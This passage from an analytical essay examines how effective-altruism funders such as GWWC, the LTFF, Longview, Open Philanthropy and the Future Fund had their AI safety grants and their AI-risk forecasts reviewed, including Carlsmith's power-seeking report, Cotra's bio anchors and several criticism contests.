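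A favourable evaluation could also influence money beyond that of GWWC's own donors. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, was matching donations to the LTFF. Claire Zabel explained in *EA Funds organisational update* that the purpose was to amplify people outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the fund and thought it a good place to give. The matching gave outside evaluators, of whom there were very few, some of Open Philanthropy's influence.

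### GWWC's stake in the Longview fund

GWWC came up with the idea for the Emerging Challenges Fund, started it in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and wrote both the launch text and the public reports on what the fund had supported. GWWC and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. GWWC had already been recommending the fund to donors, so an unfavourable verdict would have reflected badly on that advice, as well as on its idea and its choice of manager. Townsend discloses all of this near the start of the report and again when listing its limitations.

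Partway through the evaluation, GWWC stopped managing the fund's communications and Longview took them over fully. This fixed a real problem, since GWWC would no longer write a fund's publicity while advising donors on whether to give to it, and Longview became answerable for its own reports. However, the change came after the research had started, and GWWC had still helped create the fund. The experiments on disclosure suggest that declaring such a history does not remove its influence. The two organisations also kept working together. GWWC was still collecting donations for the fund in September 2026, and in *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the notice announcing the fund's closure, Longview Philanthropy thanks GWWC for four years of partnership.

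The shared legal entity was also being phased out, though not in time to affect the verdict. In November 2023, the trustees of EV UK, the British half of Effective Ventures, decided to turn all of their sponsored projects into independent organisations, which they expected to take one to two years (EV UK, 2024).

The conflict did not stop GWWC from criticising its own work. Longview's internal files almost always considered the case against a grant, but GWWC's public reports left that case out, and Townsend says so and accepts most of the blame. This is some evidence that the review was not meant to protect GWWC. But the criticism was of how GWWC had described the grants, and the greater danger was that it would be too lenient about the grants themselves.

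Townsend had earlier written that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might do more good per dollar than a typical grant from the Longview fund, but after studying both he no longer thought so. His change of mind favored the Longview fund, which GWWC had created. An unbiased reader of the files might well have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders can't check because the files are confidential.

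People from other organisations commented on the Longview draft, which was a partial safeguard. Of the three Townsend thanks, two worked at Founders Pledge, which had a competing fund, and one worked at Effective Giving. GWWC's standard was originally whether an evaluator reliably picked the most cost-effective opportunities. GWWC reworded it because external reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet it if it was taken literally. These comments were useful, but they came from people who work on the same kind of philanthropy and were therefore unlikely to question its basic assumptions.

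GWWC's *Evaluation report* on the LTFF, by the same author, had similar limitations. These included conflicts of interest, little outside expert input, and restricted access to information, partly because the fund had not been set up for this kind of evaluation.

### The review that the LTFF commissioned

The LTFF had also commissioned a review of its own, which outsiders know about only from a passing remark. On 3 June 2024, Nicolae complained in *Review of Past Grants* (2024) that EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, reported what it paid out but not what the grants achieved. One of the LTFF's managers replied that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluation, and added, "We commissioned some work in this space but were unhappy with the results". The manager hoped to find a better solution and thought this should probably be a priority for the following six months. He was almost certainly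 Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, because a colleague mentioned in the same discussion that Parikh had already responded.

He did not name the reviewer or explain what had gone wrong. Neither the reviewer's work nor a replacement seems to have been published. That work is very unlikely to have been Sempere's 2021 audit, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, because the audit is public and Sempere undertook it at another researcher's suggestion.

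"Unhappy with the results" could mean that the work was poor or that its conclusions were unwelcome. The first reading is more likely, because Parikh asked for more scrutiny in the rest of his reply. He listed seven areas of grantmaking he wanted assessed, and offered to compare Nicolae's list of disappointing grants with the fund's internal progress reports. A manager trying to hide a bad review would also have had no reason to mention it. Still, the fund decided whether anyone else would read the work, so donors have only the fund's opinion that it was not good enough.

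Suppose a donor thinks a fund is 50 percent likely to be good, and knows that it has commissioned a reviewer who praises 80 percent of good funds and 30 percent of bad ones, and criticises the rest. The fund shelves 30 percent of all reviews because the work is poor, whatever the verdict, and also shelves every competent review that criticises it. A good fund then publishes nothing 44 percent of the time and a bad one 79 percent of the time. If no review appears, the chance that the fund is good falls to 44 / (44 + 79), or about 36 percent. If the fund shelved reviews only for poor work, a missing review would not change the donor's estimate, because good and bad funds would shelve reviews equally often. A donor who never heard about the commission could not make either inference. A funder could avoid the problem by announcing each commission at the start and letting the reviewer publish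 whatever the outcome, with a reply from the fund if it thinks the work is bad.

Confidentiality would be harder to solve. EA Funds had separately told donors that it might evaluate past grants privately, because the results would make explicit which grantees had succeeded. Many of those grantees are individuals early in their careers, and a public verdict of failure could hurt them. A reviewer could publish results for groups of grants instead, but this would make the judgements harder for readers to check.

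Money was less of an obstacle. One participant in the 2024 discussion proposed spending about 2 percent of a fund's grant budget on outside evaluation. For the LTFF, which gave away about $35 million over its lifetime, that would have been about $700,000, enough for a far more thorough evaluation than GWWC's, which took 10 researcher-days. Another LTFF manager said that better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

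### Both funds close

The LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing, and Longview is also closing the Emerging Challenges Fund. Neither attributed its decision to an outside evaluation.

The LTFF's managers had decided to step back. Parikh, giving his own reasons, wrote that many more funders now support the kind of work the LTFF had backed, and that he and his colleagues had more valuable things to do than part-time grantmaking. He also found that some of his favourite grants, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. The managers chose not to pass on the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, whom donors had trusted.

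Longview gave a simpler explanation, saying that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that it thinks it is better at advising major donors. The Emerging Challenges Fund had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since August 2022. Longview suggested donors might give to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund instead, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. Until then, the Risks and Resilience Fund had been sending part of its money to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

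EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million from the LTFF's balance. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and Parikh is an adviser. The fund has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants and explain the reasoning behind some of them, with the first due by the end of 2026. These reports would help with the weakness GWWC found in the LTFF's records, provided that the internal notes improve too.

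In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can (GWWC) declines to transfer its 2023 recommendation to the new fund because the team and scope have changed. GWWC had wanted to complete several evaluations of catastrophic-risk grantmakers in 2026 and approached eight, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was "available and ready". Results are due by December. GWWC does not explain why each of the other seven was not. Some may have refused, and others may have been too new or too busy. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to judge, though GWWC does not say whether that fund was one of the eight. Founders Pledge's fund, which GWWC had hoped to evaluate in 2024, still has no evaluation.

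Donors can't tell from the phrase "available and ready" whether a fund needs six more months or doesn't want to be examined, so it would be unfair to assume that all seven have something to hide. Still, a cooperative evaluation requires consent, and a grantmaker that expects a bad verdict has the most reason to refuse. GWWC could reduce this problem by publishing which grantmakers it asked and how each one answered, although some might then refuse even to discuss an evaluation.

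GWWC also hoped that its evaluations would improve incentives among grantmakers. That requires repeating the evaluations, so that a fund that ignores criticism risks losing its recommendation to one that acts on it. GWWC later listed new evaluations of the LTFF and the Longview fund among its next priorities, but it seems to have published neither before they closed. Its 2023 verdicts, each based on about two working weeks of one person's time, guided its allocations for almost three years.

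GWWC does not currently recommend any fund that specialises in AI safety. Donations that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds, which each plan a final round of grants. Some of the later money may go to the nuclear fund, and the rest will wait for the evaluations in early 2027. If none of those candidates is good enough, GWWC expects its own researchers to choose grants with advice from experts. It would then be a grantmaker itself and would need an outside evaluator. Holding the money back will hurt good projects if they need it sooner, but it also shows that GWWC will leave its fund without a recipient when it lacks an evaluation it trusts.

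Even a full set of evaluations in 2027 would cover only a small part of the field, because GWWC advises the public and looks mainly at funds that ordinary donors can give to. Since they were founded, the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund have together given away less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025 alone.

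## Paid reviews of the arguments behind the grants

A funder can also invite outsiders to criticize the beliefs behind its grants without showing them any grant files. This avoids the confidentiality that limited GWWC, because funders often explain these beliefs in public reports, where critics can read as much as staff can. Such criticism may also matter more than a review of individual grants, since one false premise about AI could undermine hundreds of them. Between 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, a short-lived foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, both sought this kind of criticism. They wanted to know how soon AI might match human abilities in all areas, and how likely it was then to escape human control.

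### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He then divided the path from such systems to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, into six premises. He estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results:

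0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That gave about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. The method makes a report easy to review, because a reader who rejects the conclusion has to say which number is wrong.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviews whose writers agreed to publication, along with some of Carlsmith's replies. It eventually included twelve reviews, two of them anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Carlsmith says only that the reviews came from "various sources", not how the funder picked the reviewers or what it paid them, if anything. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a colleague of Carlsmith's asked reviewers to email their answers and planned to forward them to him, but offered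 to receive anything private separately.

The funder picked some reviewers who disagreed with it, including Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thought catastrophe more likely than not, and David Thorstad, a philosopher who thought it almost impossible. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Thorstad, and a panel of forecasters who reviewed the report later.

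| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Forecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look useful | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
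| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

The twelve overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent (Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares). Seven were lower than Carlsmith's estimate and five were higher. The median was about 3 percent, but a few very high estimates pulled the mean up to about 17 percent. A funder that wanted to defer to its reviewers would have had to decide how to combine their estimates, and that choice could change the result by a factor of about six.

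The breakdown did show that most of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises: the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad even thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that the AI systems in question would be feasible by 2070.

Some reviewers objected to multiplying the probabilities of six premises. People are reluctant to give any single premise more than about 90 percent, and six fairly high numbers multiply to a low one. Someone who gives each premise 80 percent ends up at 26 percent. Kokotajlo's own probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. Soares argued that survival requires many things to go right, so a fair analysis would instead multiply the probabilities of the steps to a good outcome. Eli Lifland made a similar objection and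 suggested estimating the chance of reaching a state in which nobody can deploy dangerous AI. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that estimating the odds of a good future more broadly would bring in too many unrelated risks.

Ben Garfinkel's review put the risk at 0.4 percent. He asked what "permanent disempowerment" would look like, and whether it would include a world run by digital copies of human minds. Carlsmith replied in writing that this depends on whether the copies count as human and on how deliberately people handed over power. Garfinkel also suspected that advanced AI might resemble a company made of many parts more than a single mind, in which case research on training individual models could miss the main danger. Carlsmith called the point important and useful. Garfinkel had read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith before writing his review.

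About a year after the report, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary that Stephen McAleese helped edit. Most of the reviewers had lower estimates than his, so he probably did not raise it out of deference to them. Thorstad continued his criticism in public. His *Blog update* lists three posts on the Carlsmith report in a series arguing that many claims of existential risk are exaggerated.

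### A second review by forecasters

Most of the named reviewers already worked on or near questions of AI risk. The Future Fund began a second review in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. For this review, Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, people with unusually strong records of predicting events, mostly over short periods. Some were also AI experts. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and updated their forecasts in May 2023.

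Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, a fifth of his original figure. They rated his first three premises as more likely than he had and his last three as much less likely. In other words, they expected powerful AI that is hard to make safe, but thought people would contain the damage. On a separate question, they gave a 6 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrived by 2070.

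Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. The written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. He also considered the last premise largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record matters little. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate slightly, since a higher number from the forecasters would have made him more confident.

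A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 post by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers other evidence on how well such forecasters understand AI. The commenter recalls that superforecasters in 2022 expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. An Open Philanthropy forecast from 2020 had predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. The superforecasters were too slow to expect progress. However, their low estimate of the chance of catastrophe came from the premises about damage and loss of control, where nobody has a track record, so their mistake about costs is only weak grounds for dismissing it.

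### Lin's review of the biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report anticipated billion-dollar training runs. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when AI might transform the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. She first asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and used six comparisons with biology to get a range. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, which led her to a median requirement of about 10^28 arithmetic operations. The highest was the computation performed by all animal brains since neurons evolved, about 10^41 operations. The other four used the size of the human genome or of a brain-like neural network.

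Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve each requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, while computing grew cheaper and budgets larger. Transformative AI becomes affordable in year *t* when

computation affordable in year *t* ≥ requirement with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms by year *t*.

After weighting the anchors, she arrived at a median date of about 2050.

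Jennifer Lin wrote an external review of the report in April 2022 and later shared it in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*. She does not say there who asked for it, so it may not have been commissioned. The only known payment for it is a prize from that year's effective altruism criticism contest.

Lin's first main objection was that the AI architectures of 2022 might never reach general intelligence, however much computation developers gave them. If so, the anchors based on neural networks would be estimating the computation needed for an approach that could not work. Her second concerned the evolutionary anchor, which people often treated as an upper limit because researchers with no better idea could repeat evolution's search using as much computation as evolution did. Lin replied that a search needs a defined set of designs to look through, and nobody knows how to define one that contains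 a general intelligence and is small enough to search efficiently. Searching too broad a set could take far more computation than evolution used and still not find one.

The only commenter on Lin's post praised the critique but rejected its conclusion. He thought Lin gave about a 50 percent chance that the brain depends on some architecture that current methods cannot reach, and that Cotra gave it about 10 percent. He considered 5 percent generous, and concluded that they had different intuitions. Cotra does not seem to have replied in public. In 2022 she shortened her timelines, though Lin's objections implied that they should be longer.

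Other critics proposed conflicting changes to the same anchor. A table in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* includes proposals to raise it to 10^45 or even 10^60 operations by counting the computation needed to simulate an environment. Marius Hobbhahn wanted to reduce its weight to 3 percent because evolution searches inefficiently, and Yudkowsky wanted to discard the whole framework. A funder that had paid for all of these reviews would have learned that the anchor was unreliable, but not how to correct it.

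Later events have supported Cotra's general approach more than Lin's first objection. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with recognising that AI would improve as developers scaled it up and predicting the current boom. That does not refute Lin's point about the evolutionary anchor, which is about whether the upper limit was valid.

### Prizes for changing the Future Fund's mind

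On 23 September 2022, the head of the Future Fund, Nick Beckstead, announced a three-month competition with prizes of up to $1.5 million for anyone who could change the fund's beliefs. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or transform the world as much as such AI would. He published three probabilities and the changes to them that would each earn $500,000.

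| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund offered $1.5 million for an entry that moved either of the first two probabilities below 3 percent or above 75 percent. It also offered $200,000 prizes for a new standard reference or a standard critique, even if the entry didn't change the fund's views, and smaller prizes for other useful entries.

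Stating the numbers in advance improved on a general invitation to criticise, because critics knew what the fund believed and how far they had to change its mind. But the probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he noted that his colleagues and donors might not share them. The fund also judged whether it had been persuaded, and it could save a lot of money by deciding that it had not. It did not promise to read every entry, explain its decisions or hear appeals.

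Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. Good Judgment would therefore choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000. This protected entrants better than the arrangements in the other cases here, though the panel could not make the fund change a grant.

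The arrangement never had a full test because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Within weeks, Open Philanthropy promised a similar competition, partly to test its own arguments about AI. It announced the plan on 21 November in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022). It also hoped that people who had started work for the Future Fund would publish it. When the contest opened in March 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 and on the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The prizes totaled $225,000, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize.

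The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, including some who worked on global health, and no outside panel checked their decisions. The funder kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to a particular judge's opinions. Two thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts.

The contest attracted 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners.

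| Prize | Author | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun human control |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | What comparable past cases imply about the risk |
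| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each input affects estimates of risk |

Open Philanthropy awarded another $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated existential risks. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. One participant later commented that his group had hardly argued at all. The institute was an existing grantee. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for its future research in December 2022, though none of it was specifically for the tournament.

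When a reader asked how the contest had changed the funder's views, Schukraft replied that even the judges' views had not changed "a ton". He added that Open Philanthropy did not have a single view, and that other employees might have picked other winners. Another reader asked which essays had changed anyone's probabilities, and how, but does not seem to have received an answer. A third complained in the comments on the results that nobody could tell which arguments the judges had accepted. That criticism is fair, because the judges had scored essays mainly on whether they changed beliefs. They could have published their estimates from before and after reading the essays without endorsing every claim.

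All the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Schukraft did not find this surprising, because the contest was looking for the best challenges, but people more worried than the judges could also have challenged them. Yudkowsky says it was predictable that a cautious institution would reward only critics who wanted it to worry less, and that events since then have given more cause for worry. The result fits his theory, but the funder has not published how many of the 135 entries argued for greater risk, or how good they were.

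### From a probability to a grant

When Beckstead launched the Future Fund's prize, he said that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. But a critic could win the argument without redirecting any money. Suppose a fund makes grants that do at least as much good as some benchmark, and one grant does ten times as much good as the benchmark when the probability of an AI catastrophe is 15 percent. If the grant's value is proportional to that probability, cutting the probability to 7 percent still leaves the grant at nearly five times the benchmark, so the fund would pay the critic $500,000 and keep funding the grant. It would end the grant only if the probability fell below 1.5 percent, although at 7 percent it would already have dropped a weaker grant that started at one and a half times the benchmark.

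The disagreement among Open Philanthropy's judges suggests that this problem arises in practice. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent, the same two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. Colleagues with such different views still worked for the same funder, so its spending could hardly have depended on everyone accepting one number.

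Yudkowsky believes that the central estimates did determine funding. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI would have to address the views in Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports to get funding. In December 2025 he publicly asked for evidence against this. One researcher, who had worked at a group funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that in 2020 the funder put the median time to AGI at roughly 30 years and the chance of disaster at 10 percent. But he thought those numbers made little difference to technical grants, because grantmakers preferred to prepare for scenarios where AI came earlier and was more dangerous, in which their money could do more. He also remembered a staff member refusing to state an opinion in case grantees adopted it.

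Someone who oversaw the funder's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, evidently Holden Karnofsky, also replied. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if only ten, five or three years remained, and that good decisions don't always require good predictions. He now gives more than a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2031, much sooner than he expected in 2021.

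The people recalling this have a stake in the funder's reputation, just as Yudkowsky has a stake in MIRI's. But if they are right, the reviewers tested numbers that influenced technical grants less than the funder's publications suggested. It might have been more useful to review whether there was at least a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his belief in such a chance was an important reason for giving AI such high priority, though he would probably have funded the field anyway.

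In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a structured debate between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. The worried group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. In many cases, settling one group's main uncertainty would not have changed the other's view, so each group might need different evidence to be persuaded.

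Neither funder seems to have said publicly that any of these reviews led it to start, stop or resize an AI safety grant. Beckstead told critics how much they had to change his probability estimates to win a prize, but not which grants he would drop if they succeeded.

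## The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest

The contest was open to almost any criticism of effective altruism (EA), including its philosophy, its forecasts, its social habits and the organisations that spend its money. It awarded Jennifer Lin $20,000 for her review of the biological anchors. An assessment of an AI safety funder's grants would also have been eligible for a prize. Of the 31 winning entries, 30 are public, and none of those 30 assesses such grants.

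### Rules, judges and money

Lizka Vaintrob of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Fin Moorhouse of the Future of Humanity Institute and Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving opened the contest on 1 June 2022, with a deadline of 1 September (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022). They thought there was too little good criticism, because a charity can keep raising money without achieving much and because checking other people's work earns little credit. They hoped to find errors, test important ideas, improve the general standard of criticism and keep the movement open to it. They also quoted a warning from William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, that it would be very bad if people had to hold certain beliefs to get funding.

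The judges were to consider how much an entry had changed their minds about something important, and to look for seven qualities, including being constructive, novel and aware of existing replies. An entry did not have to conclude that its target was wrong. People could enter anonymously or in private, and submit anything they had written since 25 March. The organisers set aside $100,000 for prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. They offered another $100,000 for an entry that seemed likely to change the movement's course substantially, but nobody won it.

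The money came from the FTX-backed Future Fund's regranting programme, which let selected people outside the fund recommend some of its grants. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was therefore indirectly paying for criticism of a movement that relied heavily on his donations.

The judging panel had 13 members, including the three organisers. Four had ties to CEA, one was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff and one was a research fellow at Longview Philanthropy. No judge could veto a winner, and judges were supposed to step aside when a conflict of interest would affect them. Entrants could also ask to exclude a particular judge. One member later withdrew and two more joined.

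The judges cast nearly 800 votes on 341 entries, an average of a little more than two per entry. They disqualified about 45 entries, mostly for being too old. The entries that won the top and second prizes received at least four votes each, but some of the $1,000 winners received only two. Reviewers of medical research grants hardly agree about good proposals, so luck probably decided many of the smaller prizes.

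### What the winners criticised

The organisers ended up awarding $120,000. The table sorts the 31 winning entries by main target, counting each once. The last row contains entries that assess a funder's AI safety grants. Entries that assess anything else a named organisation did, including its other grants and the models it uses to choose them, count as criticism of that organisation. "Methods" covers ways of comparing options, and "community practice" covers how people in the movement live, work and argue. "Ideas" covers the remaining entries, which dispute claims about ethics or the world.

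| Main target | Winners | Prize money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 11 | $57,000 | Lukas Gloor's alternative approach to population ethics |
| Community practice | 9 | $17,000 | Tyler Alterman on devoting one's whole life to doing good |
| A named organisation | 8 | $39,000 | Alex Bates's reconstruction of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model |
| Methods | 3 | $7,000 | Bates's guide to handling uncertainty in such models |
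| An AI safety funder's grants | 0 | $0 | None |

Bates won a total of $25,000 for two entries, which the table splits into $20,000 for the first and $5,000 for the second. Lin's review is under "ideas" because she disputes a forecast. It could reasonably go under "a named organisation", since an Open Philanthropy analyst wrote the report she reviewed, but she did not assess any grants. Jan Kulveit's entry, a list of ways money can make things worse, comes closest to the last row. The judges thought funders should pay attention to it, but noted that he relied on stylised examples and did not explain how likely the problems were.

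The count of zero has one possible exception, a private criticism for which Nuño Sempere won $1,000. He sent it directly to the organisation it criticised, which the contest organisers did not name. They encouraged him to report within 12 months how the organisation had dealt with his points, or to publish the piece if it had ignored the main ones. They announced no such deadline for the other winners.

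Of the seven public entries about organisations, three concerned GiveWell, two Open Philanthropy, one CEA and one Animal Charity Evaluators. One of the Open Philanthropy entries, also by Sempere, won $5,000. It examined about $200 million of grants for criminal justice reform and estimated that they had done less good than the funder's global health grants. The panel was therefore willing to reward criticism of a large portfolio held by the biggest AI safety funder, so the zero is unlikely to mean that the judges would have rejected criticism of the AI grants.

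A more likely reason is that critics lacked information. GiveWell publishes the spreadsheets behind its recommendations, so Bates could rebuild its model and look for mistakes. The organisers said that GiveWell's openness made it easier to criticise usefully. AI safety funders publish few such calculations, and a critic would have had to spend weeks working out what a portfolio had achieved, with only a small chance of winning a prize. Sempere had already done this in 2021 for some of the LTFF's grants, but that audit was too old to be entered.

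Fear of funders may have mattered too. Three winners used account names that made clear they were anonymous, and all three had criticised particular organisations or the way EA organisations hire. Nobody seems to have counted how many losing entries dealt with AI safety grants, so it is unclear whether critics did not write about these grants or did so and lost.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often writes about AI, argued in an essay he entered in the contest that the announcement itself discouraged the most important criticism. He was glad that the contest existed and paid well, but he thought it invited people to criticise EA's tactics and strategy while taking its basic assumptions for granted. He listed 21 of these assumptions, including utilitarianism, a heavy obligation to the future, the distribution of money through grant applications, and the importance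 of protecting the movement's reputation. He strongly disagreed with 13.

Mowshowitz based his case on a close reading of the rules. The organisers wanted to reward entries that changed their minds, but they also listed other virtues they would look for. Mowshowitz thought that changing their minds was a sufficient test, and that judging the virtues separately would favour entries that merely looked like good criticism. Most of the organisers' explanation of "critical" described how an entry could qualify without disagreeing with its target. The request for constructive suggestions worried him more, because people who saw a serious problem but had no solution might keep quiet. He also thought that a panel of insiders would deter anyone with criticism that insiders would not want to hear.

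Mowshowitz did not accuse the organisers of doing this deliberately. He was describing what readers would infer, and he conceded that a literal reading of the rules would not support all of his claims. One commenter complained that he had rejected many of EA's assumptions without explaining why. Mowshowitz replied that he would never have finished if he had explained every disagreement.

The results contradict the strong version of Mowshowitz's objection. Gloor won one of the top prizes for an approach in which everyone must meet a minimal standard of decency but may largely decide for themselves what to do beyond that. This conflicts with both utilitarianism and the heavy obligation on Mowshowitz's list. Smaller prizes went to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who challenged the usual way of weighing risks to humanity by adding risk aversion, and to Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who criticised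 how the movement promotes vegan diets. Mowshowitz himself won $1,000, although many of the judges disagreed with him and all the judges had a conflict of interest.

His worry about constructive suggestions is better supported. In their published comments, the judges faulted at least seven winners, including Lin, Alterman and Mowshowitz, for vague recommendations, for offering no alternative or for giving decision-makers too little practical help. One judge suspected that the entries that went furthest in attacking EA's foundations tended to make the fewest usable recommendations, perhaps because doing either takes a lot of work. If that is right, a preference for constructive entries puts fundamental criticism at a disadvantage even when the judges are fair. These seven won anyway, but the winning entries don't show how many other critics lost for this reason or decided not to enter.

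Bob Jacobs's essay *How democratic is effective altruism, really?* is about the influence of a few wealthy donors and the movement's lack of democratic procedures. In a discussion of the essay after the contest, one participant went through the summaries of the winning entries, looking for arguments that a sceptical outsider might make or that might lead a member to leave. The participant counted only four such entries, which together won $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. They were Alterman's, the physicist Michael Nielsen's notes on the movement, a post about disillusionment, and Abraham Rowe's *Critiques of EA that I want to read*, a list of criticisms that he had not yet seen anyone write.

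That count is rather strict, since it leaves out Gloor, and anyone he persuaded would have to give up much of the utilitarian case for EA. But even on a looser count, most of the prizes went to people who were trying to improve the movement's work. The participant was therefore fair to conclude that the contest was mostly not about criticism of effective altruism as such. That conclusion also matches the weaker version of Mowshowitz's prediction.

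One of the judges, a self-described left-leaning non-consequentialist, largely agreed with Mowshowitz and noticed that EA's loudest online critics had not taken part. People who want the movement to disappear have little reason to help improve it. The judge also repeated Nielsen's suggestion that a second panel, of people strongly opposed to EA, should judge the same entries. That panel would have had its own biases, but comparing its winners with the first panel's would have shown how much the choice depended on the judges' premises. Having judges step aside over conflicts of interest does not address that dependence.

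### What one judge learned

The organisers reflected briefly on the contest when they announced the results, and one judge, who had read 170 of the entries, published a more candid retrospective, *What I learned from the criticism contest*. The judge thought the contest had gone very well and had produced dozens of new points, but most entrants had made the same few criticisms, some of which dated from 2011. This might mean that the movement ignores its critics or that critics don't read one another. The judge mentioned plans for a public tracker of criticisms, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

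Academic entrants often criticised EA as it had been in about 2015, before its shift towards the long-term future. Many suggestions would have made the movement more conventional, and the judge thought that adopting all of them would destroy it. The judge was more sympathetic to the complaint that EA's choice of causes depends on difficult philosophical questions, and that people in the movement rarely act as if they know this. That criticism applies directly to AI safety funders, whose grants depend on a judgement that AI deserves more money than other problems.

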